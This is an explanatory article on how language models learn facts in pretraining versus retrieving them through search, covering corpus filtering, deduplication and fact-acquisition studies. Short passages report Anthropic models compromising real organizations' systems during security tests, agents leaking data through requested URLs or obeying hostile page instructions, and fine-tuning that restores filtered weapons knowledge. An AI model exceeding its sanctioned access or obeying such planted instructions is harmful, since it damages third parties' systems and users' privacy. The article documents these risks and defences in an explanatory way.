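# How large AI models take in knowledge from training data, and what changes when they are connected to the internet

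## Two ways a model can know something

A large AI model is a computer program that answers questions, writes text and code and, increasingly, operates other software. Most of what it can state comes from training, in which its developers run an enormous collection of text and other data through it and adjust it as they go. Many models are also connected to a search engine, a company's files or the open internet, which lets them use material that was not part of their training. The two sources go out of date at different speeds, and correcting errors in them takes different methods. In public discussion, people often treat "trained on the internet" and "connected to the internet" as the same thing.

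### The basic terms

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The corpus is all the text and other data that developers train the model on. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. The weights stay fixed when the model is in use.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. For a passage x₁, …, xₙ, a model with weights w assigns a probability p to each token xₜ, given x₁ to xₜ₋₁. The training procedure then changes w to lower the sum of −log p over the passage. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum. Nobody marks the facts in the text or specifies which tokens matter.

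Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the developer Casey Chu explains how OpenAI trained an agent (a model that runs in a loop, choosing tools and reading their results until a task is done). The team gave the model its tools, and Chu describes the next step as "lock it in a room, and it experiments". His colleague Issa Fulford says the amount of data is minuscule compared with pretraining, and that the model must already manage the basics of a task before this stage begins. If that holds generally, pretraining supplies most of the facts, and reinforcement learning mainly shapes what the model does with them, including when it runs a search.

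Repeating this process is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Context is the text available to a model while it answers. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to add information to a model's input, defines it as the visible sequence of tokens during generation: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages that software has put there. Knowledge in the weights, which most of the research literature calls "parametric knowledge", is what a model can state without being given the information in its context.

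The knowledge in a model's weights is limited by its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training corpus holds little or nothing. Every model has a cutoff because developers stop collecting data at some point. The weights do not update on their own, but developers can retrain the model fully or train it further on a small amount of new material. *PentaRAG* (2025), a paper on retrieval systems for companies, therefore overstates the limit when it says that a model trained on a fixed snapshot cannot take in new documents without full retraining.

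### One fact, two routes

Suppose that the small town of Ostley elects a new mayor, Joan Pettit, in May, after twelve years under Martin Cole.

The local newspaper reports the result. Weeks or months later, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, downloads the report. If the developer's filters keep the page, software splits it into tokens, and the model trains on it during pretraining along with an immense number of other pages. After the words "the new mayor of Ostley, Joan", the model might give "Pettit" a probability of 1 in 100. The loss, which measures prediction error, would then be 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). An adjustment that doubled the probability would reduce the loss to 3.9. The adjustment changes weights that the model also uses for countless other predictions. Training then continues with other text, without storing a copy of the page or a record of where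 the name came from.

Twelve years of articles about Mayor Cole, however, make the model more likely to answer "Cole". Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) point out in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* that rare facts leave a weaker trace in the weights than frequent ones. The name of a small town's mayor is a rare fact. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) uses the term "intra-memory conflict" for contradictory knowledge within one set of weights. A model released the following year may therefore answer Pettit, Cole or some third name, equally fluently. If its cutoff falls before May, it could give the right answer only by a lucky guess.

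A user asks a model with a search tool who the mayor of Ostley is. The model writes a tool call, which is structured output that other software carries out, in this case a search request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then produces its answer token by token, with the town's own web page in its context. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the weights. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for storing knowledge outside models, notes that the contents of a context window disappear when the session ends. When another user asks the same question, the model either searches again or answers from its weights.

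The weights still matter on this route, because they determine whether the model searches and how it uses the results. According to Augenstein, studies indicate that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, so a model may still answer "Cole" even when the page names Pettit. Retrieved text usually helps, though. *KScope* (2025) reports that, across nine models and four sets of questions, supporting passages significantly raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly and consistently. In some cases, the added text left a model guessing at random.

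Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested fifteen models on both recall and search. For recall, they asked 2,104 questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia and gave the models no tools. For search, they asked different questions and supplied a search tool. Recall scores ran from 15.8% to 76.4%, and search scores from 60.0% to 83.8%. The difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the gain from searching, because the questions differ and the team kept only recall questions that a group of open-source models found hard. GPT-5 mini was near the bottom on recall with 16.0% but scored 67.9% on search, above several models whose recall scores were two or three times as high.

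A cleaner method is to test the same system on the same questions with and without search. *REDSearcher* (2026) does this for a search agent of the same name and other systems. The agent scored lowest of the systems compared without tools and improved substantially with them. Several other strong systems still had fair scores without tools, so part of their success with tools may also have come from recall.

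### Training on a database

When a company trains a model on its database, software first turns each record into text. A row with a town, an office, a name and a date becomes "Joan Pettit has been mayor of Ostley since May", often in several wordings. Training then adjusts the model's weights on these sentences as it would on any others, and the database itself does not end up inside the model.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured how much of a database a model can learn through this kind of training. They took 800 records from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities. Each record pairs a term with an identifier, such as ataxia (a loss of coordination) with HP:0001251. They phrased every record in five ways and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, for 20 passes, so it saw each record 100 times. Before training, the model got 2.8% of the pairs right.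 By the end it had learned 71.9%, counting a pair as learned once the model answered it correctly, even if it later got that pair wrong.

In a companion run on the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, the researchers tracked 43 pairs that the model had right before training. It got 24 of them wrong at some point during training, more often when the pair was missing from the training set. The model is small, and the researchers tried only one training configuration. They also cite earlier work suggesting that up to 100 passes can bring near-complete learning. Still, an ordinary database would have returned all 800 records after one import, without damage to its other entries.

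In slides on knowledge bases, the computer scientist Fabian Suchanek illustrates the difference between a database and a language model with two dots on a graph. The database stores the dots, and the language model generalizes from them to a line. The line gives values for points that nobody entered, which is why a model can handle questions worded differently from its training data, but those values may be false.

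The most obvious loss is exact lookup. A database query for the mayor of Ostley returns the same stored name every time, or reports that no record exists. A model instead generates a likely continuation of the prompt. Developers can train it to answer "I don't know", but that answer is also a prediction, so the model can give it when it could have produced the right name, or produce a wrong name when it should have given it.

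The weights also don't hold a source for each entry, whereas a database can record the origin and date of every row. A model working from its weights can give a reference, but it generates the reference by the same process as the claim, so the reference needs checking just as much. With retrieval, the page is in the model's context and a reader can open it.

Developers can correct a database by editing a row, but to correct a model they must retrain it, train it further and risk the kind of loss seen with the 24 gene pairs, or alter selected weights directly, which is called model editing. *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023) rejects model editing altogether, however well any single method performs, arguing that language models were never suitable for storing facts. Even a reader who doubts so broad a conclusion can accept that a developer with thousands of changing facts should not keep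 them in the weights.

Deleting information from a model is even harder. A database administrator can remove a row from the database and its backups and show that it is gone. A model's weights contain no such row, and taking a page out of the training corpus affects only models trained afterwards.

Access rights are mostly lost when a model learns records in training. A personnel database can show salaries to the payroll office and hide them from everyone else. A trained model uses the same weights for every user, so anyone who can question it may be able to get whatever it learned from the salary table. Developers can train it to refuse, but that only makes refusal more likely and doesn't block access. Records that only some users may see belong in a store that checks permissions before it releases any text into the model's context.

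Some researchers try to regain the control a database offers by keeping facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that learns during pretraining to query an external database instead of recalling facts. A question outside the database's scope then produces a failed lookup that software can detect, whereas an ordinary model with retrieval typically falls back on its weights. The limited memory model depends on its database for factual information, however, and databases have gaps of their own. Gao and colleagues note that Cyc, a knowledge base built by hand, remained incomplete despite large investments. Razniewski (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, argued that language models cannot replace explicit knowledge bases but can help to extend and curate them.

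### Three meanings of "connecting" a model

A model doesn't need a connection to the web to be trained on data collected from it. Crawlers fetch the pages, and the developer stores them on its own machines and trains the model on those files. Site owners may object to the copying, but pretraining doesn't require sending anything the model produces to their sites.

When a model uses the live web during reinforcement learning, it sends requests to real sites while its weights are still changing, and it earns reward for whatever works. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* relays OpenAI's reasoning that such access helps to teach web skills but also gives a capable agent with unintended aims a chance to affect systems beyond the company's control. A cached web, a stored copy of pages that a model can search and browse, can teach much of the same skill without sending requests to real sites. TechCentral.ie's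 *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a cached web and that Anthropic has disabled live web access in its internal evaluations, though neither decision keeps web pages out of the training corpus.

Most users think of connecting a model to the internet as giving a finished model live access. The model's weights are fixed by then, so a fetched page affects only the current answer, unless the developer collects the conversation as training data for another model. A finished model can also work from stored pages. In its help page on offline web search, OpenAI describes a mode that searches only the company's indexed and cached content, and warns customers against using it when they need proof that a source was current. A copy of Ostley's website saved in April would still name Martin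 Cole.

### Reading and acting

A connected model can read, by fetching text into its context, or act, by changing something outside itself, such as sending a message, submitting a form, paying a bill, or running code on another machine. The two overlap because every fetch also sends information out. If an agent requests a web address that ends in the user's email address, whoever runs the site receives the email address. OpenAI has built safeguards against this kind of leak, but cautions on its page about link safety for agents that they do not make the content of a page trustworthy or its instructions harmless.

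Connecting a model to the internet makes it both more useful and more dangerous. With search, it can name a mayor elected after its cutoff and show the page where it found her name. With a browser that can fill in forms, it can book an appointment at her office. A connected agent's mistakes can immediately affect systems whose owners never agreed to take part, while an unconnected model's mistakes remain text until a person acts on them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), three Anthropic models compromised the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. The possible harm depends heavily on the permissions that come with the connection. A model that can only search cached pages can do much less harm than one using a browser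 logged in to someone's bank.

Developers first assemble the corpus, then train the model and test what it can state and what it can repeat word for word. Once they understand how a passage affects the model in training, they can see how planted text does harm and how to guard the corpus against it. As the knowledge in the weights goes out of date, developers have to choose between retraining the model and having it look things up, which requires connecting it to search, browsers and other tools. They must then protect the model from hostile instructions in what it reads, and protect other people's systems from what the model does online. Legal duties on data and access apply from the first crawl onwards, but they are easier to judge once the technical steps are clear.

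## Assembling the training corpus

Developers building a training corpus collect far more text than they will use and discard most of it in stages. Few companies publish the details. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI calls private AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. The best view of the work therefore comes from open corpora such as FineWeb, an English web corpus from the company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) released the processing code along with the data. They also trained more than 70 small models to compare processing choices, which took an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 chips.

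| Stage of FineWeb | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, adult-site blocklist, language filter, first quality rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each crawl | 20 trillion |
| Further quality rules | 15 trillion |
| Educational subset (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### Crawling or licensing

FineWeb begins with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which takes engineering that most groups cannot afford. Any crawl misses pages behind a login or a paywall, and pages that no other page links to.

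A developer can instead restrict the corpus to text with a suitable licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two models trained on this text, each with seven billion weights, were competitive with the Llama 1 and 2 models of that size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. Those Llama models are small and old, so the result does not show whether a leading model could be trained on only public-domain and openly licensed text.

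Licence rules also have odd effects. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers accepted any dataset that its publisher had put on Hugging Face under an open licence, without asking how the publisher had obtained the text. This rule saved them from reviewing every source, but it also excluded much of the Tamil text they had collected themselves, including blogs and scanned books. They later readmitted the readable part, about 0.9 billion tokens. An open licence on a dataset doesn't settle who owns the text inside it, which is discussed with copyright and opt-outs under legal duties.

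### Getting the text out, tables included

The code of a web page mixes the article with menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text left in it. They instead ran trafilatura, a text-extraction program, on the raw pages. This takes more computing, but a model trained on the result scored clearly higher than one trained on Common Crawl's plain text.

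Text extraction can damage tables more than prose. In the page's code, every cell has a row and a column. If the extractor writes the cells out one after another, a table of Ostley's mayors becomes "Martin Cole 2014 2026 Joan Pettit 2026", and the model has to infer which year began a term and which ended one. The Alice AI team at the Russian search company Yandex reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that its parser converts pages to Markdown, a plain-text notation that can keep rows and columns apart. A long table can still be split during pretraining. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the open model of that name processes 8,192 tokens at a time at that stage. Rows that fall after a cut lose their column headings unless software repeats them.

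When database records are turned into sentences, whoever writes the sentence template decides which fields appear. The identifiers that link one table to another are often lost. An empty field may be left out or appear as the word "null", and a phrase like "current mayor" stays in the text after it has stopped being true.

To collect Russian legal codes, the Alice AI team used simple rules to find candidate pages and a model to pick out the individual articles. The team then removed duplicates and identified repealed provisions, which would otherwise read exactly like those in force. Before this work, the team's base model reproduced the right provision in only 6% of cases when given an article number.

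Numbers can also go missing before a developer sees the text. The *Agaram* developers dropped one Tamil source after they read samples and found that placeholders had replaced the numbers and English words.

### Language and quality filters

Penedo and colleagues blocked known adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and applied rules against repetitive or malformed text, which left 36 trillion tokens. The language filter probably caused most of the loss. *FLUX* (2026) reports how many tokens each filter removed from part of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Of the initial 424.9 billion tokens, language identification removed 344.0 billion (81%), and the standard quality rules removed 5.8 billion.

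After removing duplicates, the FineWeb team tested more filtering rules, taken from an older corpus called C4. Dropping every line without closing punctuation improved one benchmark score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens, so the team left that rule out and kept the others. It then added three rules of its own, which remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

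A council page that is mostly a table of past mayors has short lines and few full stops, so it would fail two of these rules. The *FLUX* pipeline has a rule on the proportion of words that contain letters, which removed 2.25 billion tokens. Pages of figures are the most likely to fail it. The FineWeb team chose its rules by scores on tests of common sense and schoolbook knowledge, and losing such pages would barely affect those scores.

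Developers can also have a model judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and the team trained a much smaller classifier on those scores. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours. Pages that scored 3 or more made up 1.3 trillion tokens, and a small model trained on them rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. But the classifier also reduced coverage of business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and places. It is probably the wrong filter for a model that should know who runs Ostley. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning most of a corpus with hand-written rules to keep a classifier's biases out of it.

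### Removing duplicates

Web crawls collect the same text repeatedly because it appears on mirrors, aggregators and template-built sites, and because crawlers revisit pages. Exact matching catches the most obvious duplicates. In *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, removing repeated web addresses cut 53.2% of documents, and removing identical or empty documents cut 14.9% of the rest.

For near-copies, the FineWeb team used MinHash. The software breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words, applies 112 hash functions (which turn each sequence into a number) and keeps the smallest number from each function. If two pages share a proportion s of their combined sequences, any one of these numbers matches with probability s. The software sorts the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. The chance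 of that is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% for pages that overlap by half, 77% at an overlap of three quarters, and over 99.9% at nine tenths. The software then keeps one page from each cluster, at random.

MinHash deduplication can remove most of a database published as web pages. Suppose a site builds a page for every town from one template, changing only the town, the mayor and a date. The pages overlap almost completely, so MinHash will treat them as copies and may keep only one.

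Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on the result did little better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text, they found that a model trained on the remaining text did worse than one trained on the removed text, because the remaining text held more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages tend to stay online, so they recur from crawl to crawl. The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better scores.

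The drawback is that the same page can appear in dozens of snapshots, so twelve years of pages about Mayor Cole keep much of their weight in the training data. Other teams still deduplicate across crawls. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, quality classification followed by deduplication across 71 web collections reduced 176 billion tokens to 41 billion. That reduction combines both steps, so it doesn't show how much deduplication removed on its own.

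### Removing personal data

FineWeb's public release anonymizes email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), which software can find cheaply by their patterns. This step also removes the Ostley council's contact address, but it leaves names and other information about the people named. Deleting names would remove much more private information, but it would also remove the fact that Joan Pettit is mayor. Pattern matching can't distinguish an office-holder from a private person, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to pay for a model or a human to judge the page.

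### Setting the mixture

FineWeb consists entirely of web pages, and its makers suggest that adding books or speech transcripts might improve it. Most developers combine sources. The *Olmo 3* team pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens of its best material mixed with exercises, and finally on long documents. *Index SLM* describes Index-1.9B, a model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens with Chinese and English in a ratio of 4 to 5. Code made up 6% of the corpus. Books, encyclopedias, papers and science material made up about 10%, and the developers raised that share late in pretraining.

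With a fixed training budget, every added source leaves fewer tokens for the others. The Alice AI team added several trillion tokens of science and engineering pages. Engineering scores rose but other scores fell, so the team filtered the addition down to several hundred billion tokens. Developers can only make such corrections if they know where each document came from. For *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, the developers kept a source label, a language tag and a quality score with the cleaned text, so they could report a mixture of 73% general web text, 24% legal text and 3% encyclopedia.

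### Looking for gaps in factual coverage

A corpus of trillions of tokens can still lack the page that answers an ordinary question. The Alice AI team found evidence of this by comparing a small model that could search the internet with a larger model that could not. The small model did much better on short factual questions, so the answers were online. Either the larger model's corpus lacked those pages, or the model had trained on them without learning the answers.

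To find out which, the team retrieved useful pages for its test questions and confirmed that training on them raised factual scores. It then looked for those pages in the corpus and found only 35% in the final version. The filters had removed another 24%, and 41% had never been in the raw collection. The team used the pages only for diagnosis and did not add them to the corpus, because that would have meant training for its own test.

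Afterwards it treated factual web pages as a separate component of the corpus with its own selection process. It doubled the raw collection and trained a classifier with eight billion weights to recognize factual pages. Running that classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so filters that need less compute discard most pages first, and the large classifier runs on only about 5% of the pages. This cascade keeps roughly 95% of the relevant pages while using less than a tenth of the compute.

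In training runs of 2 trillion tokens, the full new corpus, including rewritten text, raised the score on HardMultiQA, the team's harder factual test, from 51.2% to 56.1%. But coverage improved mainly in the areas the team focused on. The finished model beats two larger models on the team's Russian factual tests but scores 79.0% on TriviaQA, an English quiz, where both larger models score above 89%. The team relies on search for rare and fast-changing facts.

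### Rewritten and synthetic text

Once the right pages are in the corpus, developers can have a model restate them. The Alice AI team tested this on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to a test. Training on repeated copies of the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Training on rewrites alone scored 2.3 points higher, and training on originals, rewrites and question-and-answer pairs together scored 6.9 points higher.

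At first the gain disappeared in long training runs. The team attributes this to each fact making up a smaller share of a much larger corpus. The team recovered some of the gain by rewriting about 30% of its factual web pages, but generating text for the rest would have cost too much. A model can also introduce errors when it rewrites text. For legal text, the team checked citations and removed incorrect ones.

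Uniform synthetic text can teach a model unwanted habits. In one case, many generated answers about people's ages also gave their dates of birth and death. When the prompt then included an example with a birth year, the trained model answered a question about the poet Lermontov's age with "1814", the year he was born. Varying the style and setting of the answers removed the effect in the cases tested. Long synthetic documents caused a different problem. The model had been trained only on questions whose answers were in the supplied text, so it relied on such text too much, and irrelevant documents lowered its factual scores by 30–40%. Training with irrelevant documents reduced that loss to 10%.

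### Leaving out dangerous subject matter

Developers can also use filters to keep knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, filtering out text related to biological threats for some of them. They then tested the models on biology knowledge that is a proxy for weapons expertise but not itself dangerous.

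A language model was used to list key terms from 24,453 documents in the target area. The strong filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have removed from the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

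The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, lowered those scores further. Filtering did not lower scores on general tests. Its clearest advantage was in resisting the researchers' attempts to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen subject). The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the after-training methods withstood.

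Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, which was already low. General, code and prose scores did not drop significantly. The team also learned to distrust classifier tests, because the method that did best on artificial examples slightly raised harmful knowledge when they added it as a second filter for the real corpus.

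Both experiments used models far weaker than today's best. The evidence on how model size affects filtering is encouraging but limited. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduces the target knowledge more in larger models. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly.

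Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using text it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well with the abstract in their context. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tried. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore use what its corpus lacked, as long as the material is online. A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from this by giving trusted users access to a restricted collection and withholding it from everyone else. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, calls filtering alone insufficient for such models.

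Methods stronger than filtering are at an early stage. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added training steps that worsened a model's predictions on medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. At one billion weights, matching a model trained on unfiltered data took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

### Whether human text is running out

Research papers often take the shortage for granted. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) states that high-quality data is already exhausted, citing earlier work that includes a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. The 2024 version of that forecast estimated that, if trends continued, training sets would equal the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This is a projection, and the amount of usable text depends heavily on the filtering standard. With the filters described above, the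 same crawls yield 15 trillion tokens under one standard and 1.3 trillion under another.

Training text is short for some recent models but not others. The *Olmo 3* team had enough to plan its pretraining as a single pass over 5.9 trillion tokens. The Alice AI team trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, and could still double its raw collection by processing more web addresses. Developers working in smaller languages do face a shortage. The Tamil developers had 39.4 billion unique tokens and repeated some to reach 50 billion, and the *Manacá-1B* developers used each of their 20.1 billion tokens about twice. The companies with the largest models would run out first, but they don't publish their token counts.

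Developers can also get more from the text they have. According to Ai2's *Newsletter March 2026* (2026), the institute's Olmo Hybrid model matched Olmo 3 on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. If that held for larger models and other subjects, it would delay the shortage about as much as doubling the corpus would.

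## What training does to the contents of the corpus

During pretraining, software cuts the finished corpus into sequences of tokens, shuffles them and feeds them to the model in batches. The loss for the whole corpus is the loss for a single passage, added up over every document. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write it as

L(w) = −Σₘ Σᵢ log p(tₘ,ᵢ | tₘ,₁, …, tₘ,ᵢ₋₁; w)

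where tₘ,ᵢ is token i of document m and w again stands for the weights. Pretraining has no other goal, so a fact enters the weights only in so far as it helps to predict text.

Suppose the model reaches the sentence "The new mayor of Ostley is Joan Pettit", and that after "is" it gives "Joan" a probability of 1% and "Martin" 60%. Behind the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary is a score, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The procedure therefore pushes the score of "Joan" up with a strength of 0.99 and the score of "Martin" down with a strength of 0.60. It then works backwards through the model, calculates how much each weight contributed to those scores, and changes all the weights slightly:

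w ← w − η∇L

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, averaged over the batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The sentence about Ostley shares this step with thousands of unrelated sequences, many of which push the same weights in other directions.

### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of one such step. They took partly trained versions of an early OLMo model and resumed pretraining on its usual data, adding passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the batches. Some passages appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart, some appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to 1,800 short phrases. Some phrases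 completed a sentence from a passage, some completed a paraphrase of such a sentence, and some required combining information from several sentences.

Each exposure raised the log probability of the phrases almost at once, most for the exact sentences and least for the combinations. The gain then shrank until the passage came round again. The share of the gain still left, R, fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

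R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

The team calls this a power law, though the formula is logarithmic. Suppose the gain from an exposure shrinks by a quarter of its original size with each tenfold increase in steps. Half of the gain is then left after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000. If a page about Joan Pettit turns up every 500 steps, each exposure adds to what remains of the last, and her name eventually becomes the most likely answer. With 20,000 steps between pages, the gain from each is gone before the next appears, however long training continues.

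The "learnability threshold" is Chang and colleagues' term for the longest interval between exposures that still allows knowledge to build up. They suggest that it explains why models do badly on rare facts. They estimated the threshold by following their passages for about 2,000 steps and extending the fitted lines to zero, and they note that the real threshold probably varies with the type of fact. In the same experiment, a model with seven billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with one billion, but a model late in pretraining gained no more than the same model early on. When the team cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, forgetting sped up so much that the estimated threshold shrank by a factor of dozens.

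Models also recall real facts better when those facts occur more often in the corpus. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on facts in many languages throughout pretraining and found that frequency was the main influence on recall, whatever the language. The model also got some rare facts right in other languages because it had learned them in English. This transfer happened mostly early in pretraining and was largely confined to relations between named people, places and organizations. A Portuguese speaker asking about Ostley might benefit from it, since "Joan Pettit" is spelled the same in both languages.

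### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

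When each person had only one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. They did best on birth dates, with 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained 1,350 times on every biography, also failed.

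Varying the text fixed the problem. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was only 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order, and 70% with the same sentences in five different orders.

To see why, the researchers froze the trained models and fitted a simple classifier to their internal activity at different points in a biography. In the models trained on single biographies, the classifier identified a person's employer from the activity at the name with only about 2% accuracy. Accuracy reached nearly 100% only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had learned something like "the person born on this date, who went to this university, works at this company", which helps it recite the biography but not answer a question that gives only the name. After varied training, the classifier could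 identify all six attributes from the activity straight after the name.

Converting a database to training text with a sentence template that puts the columns in the same order for every row recreates the condition in which these models failed. Adding questions and answers to pretraining is another remedy. When the training text included questions and answers about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with one biography each. Varied text about some people also improved the answers about people with only one biography. A model trained on the web, where thousands of people are described in many ways, may therefore need less variety for each new fact than these small models did.

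### Different wordings and different views

Chang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from varied wording. Repeating identical text produced larger gains at first but faster forgetting, and the two methods ended roughly level. The difference in forgetting was also small. At the latest stage of pretraining they tested, it had disappeared for paraphrased sentences and reversed for phrases that required combining several sentences.

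Lee and colleagues investigated this disagreement and report that paraphrasing helps only at smaller batch sizes. The two earlier teams also measured different things. Chang and colleagues tested whether a model could complete a sentence, while Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether it could answer a question after fine-tuning, the task on which fixed wording reduced performance most.

Training time also matters. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) inserted 100 artificial facts into sequences generated from ten templates and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. Models learned a fact more slowly when it appeared in many templates. But with some kinds of template, a model that had seen a fact in only one or two could not produce it in the others, however long it trained. When training was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best. The models had only four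 layers and a very small vocabulary, so the exact numbers won't apply to large models, though the pattern may. The small models did learn in the stages described in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which accuracy on facts stays flat for a while before it climbs.

Lee and colleagues tried going beyond paraphrase for more complicated material. They took 36 documents published after OLMo 2's training cutoff: computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports. They had another model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, and called these versions auxiliary views. They then resumed pretraining a seven-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, giving it the same number of tokens about the documents in each condition, and tested it with multiple-choice questions.

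| Training text about the documents | Factual questions | Questions requiring inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The views helped even with factual questions, which is surprising because the team wrote those questions from sentences in the originals, and the views contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did. The quality of the model that wrote the views made little difference. Larger models gained more from the views, and a model with one billion weights gained almost nothing.

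Even in the best condition, the model got more than half of the factual questions wrong. Training on the views alone also made it worse at completing factual sentences than training on the originals did, so a developer who needs the model to learn exact wording, such as that of a statute, has to keep the original text in the mixture.

### Recognizing, recalling and using a fact

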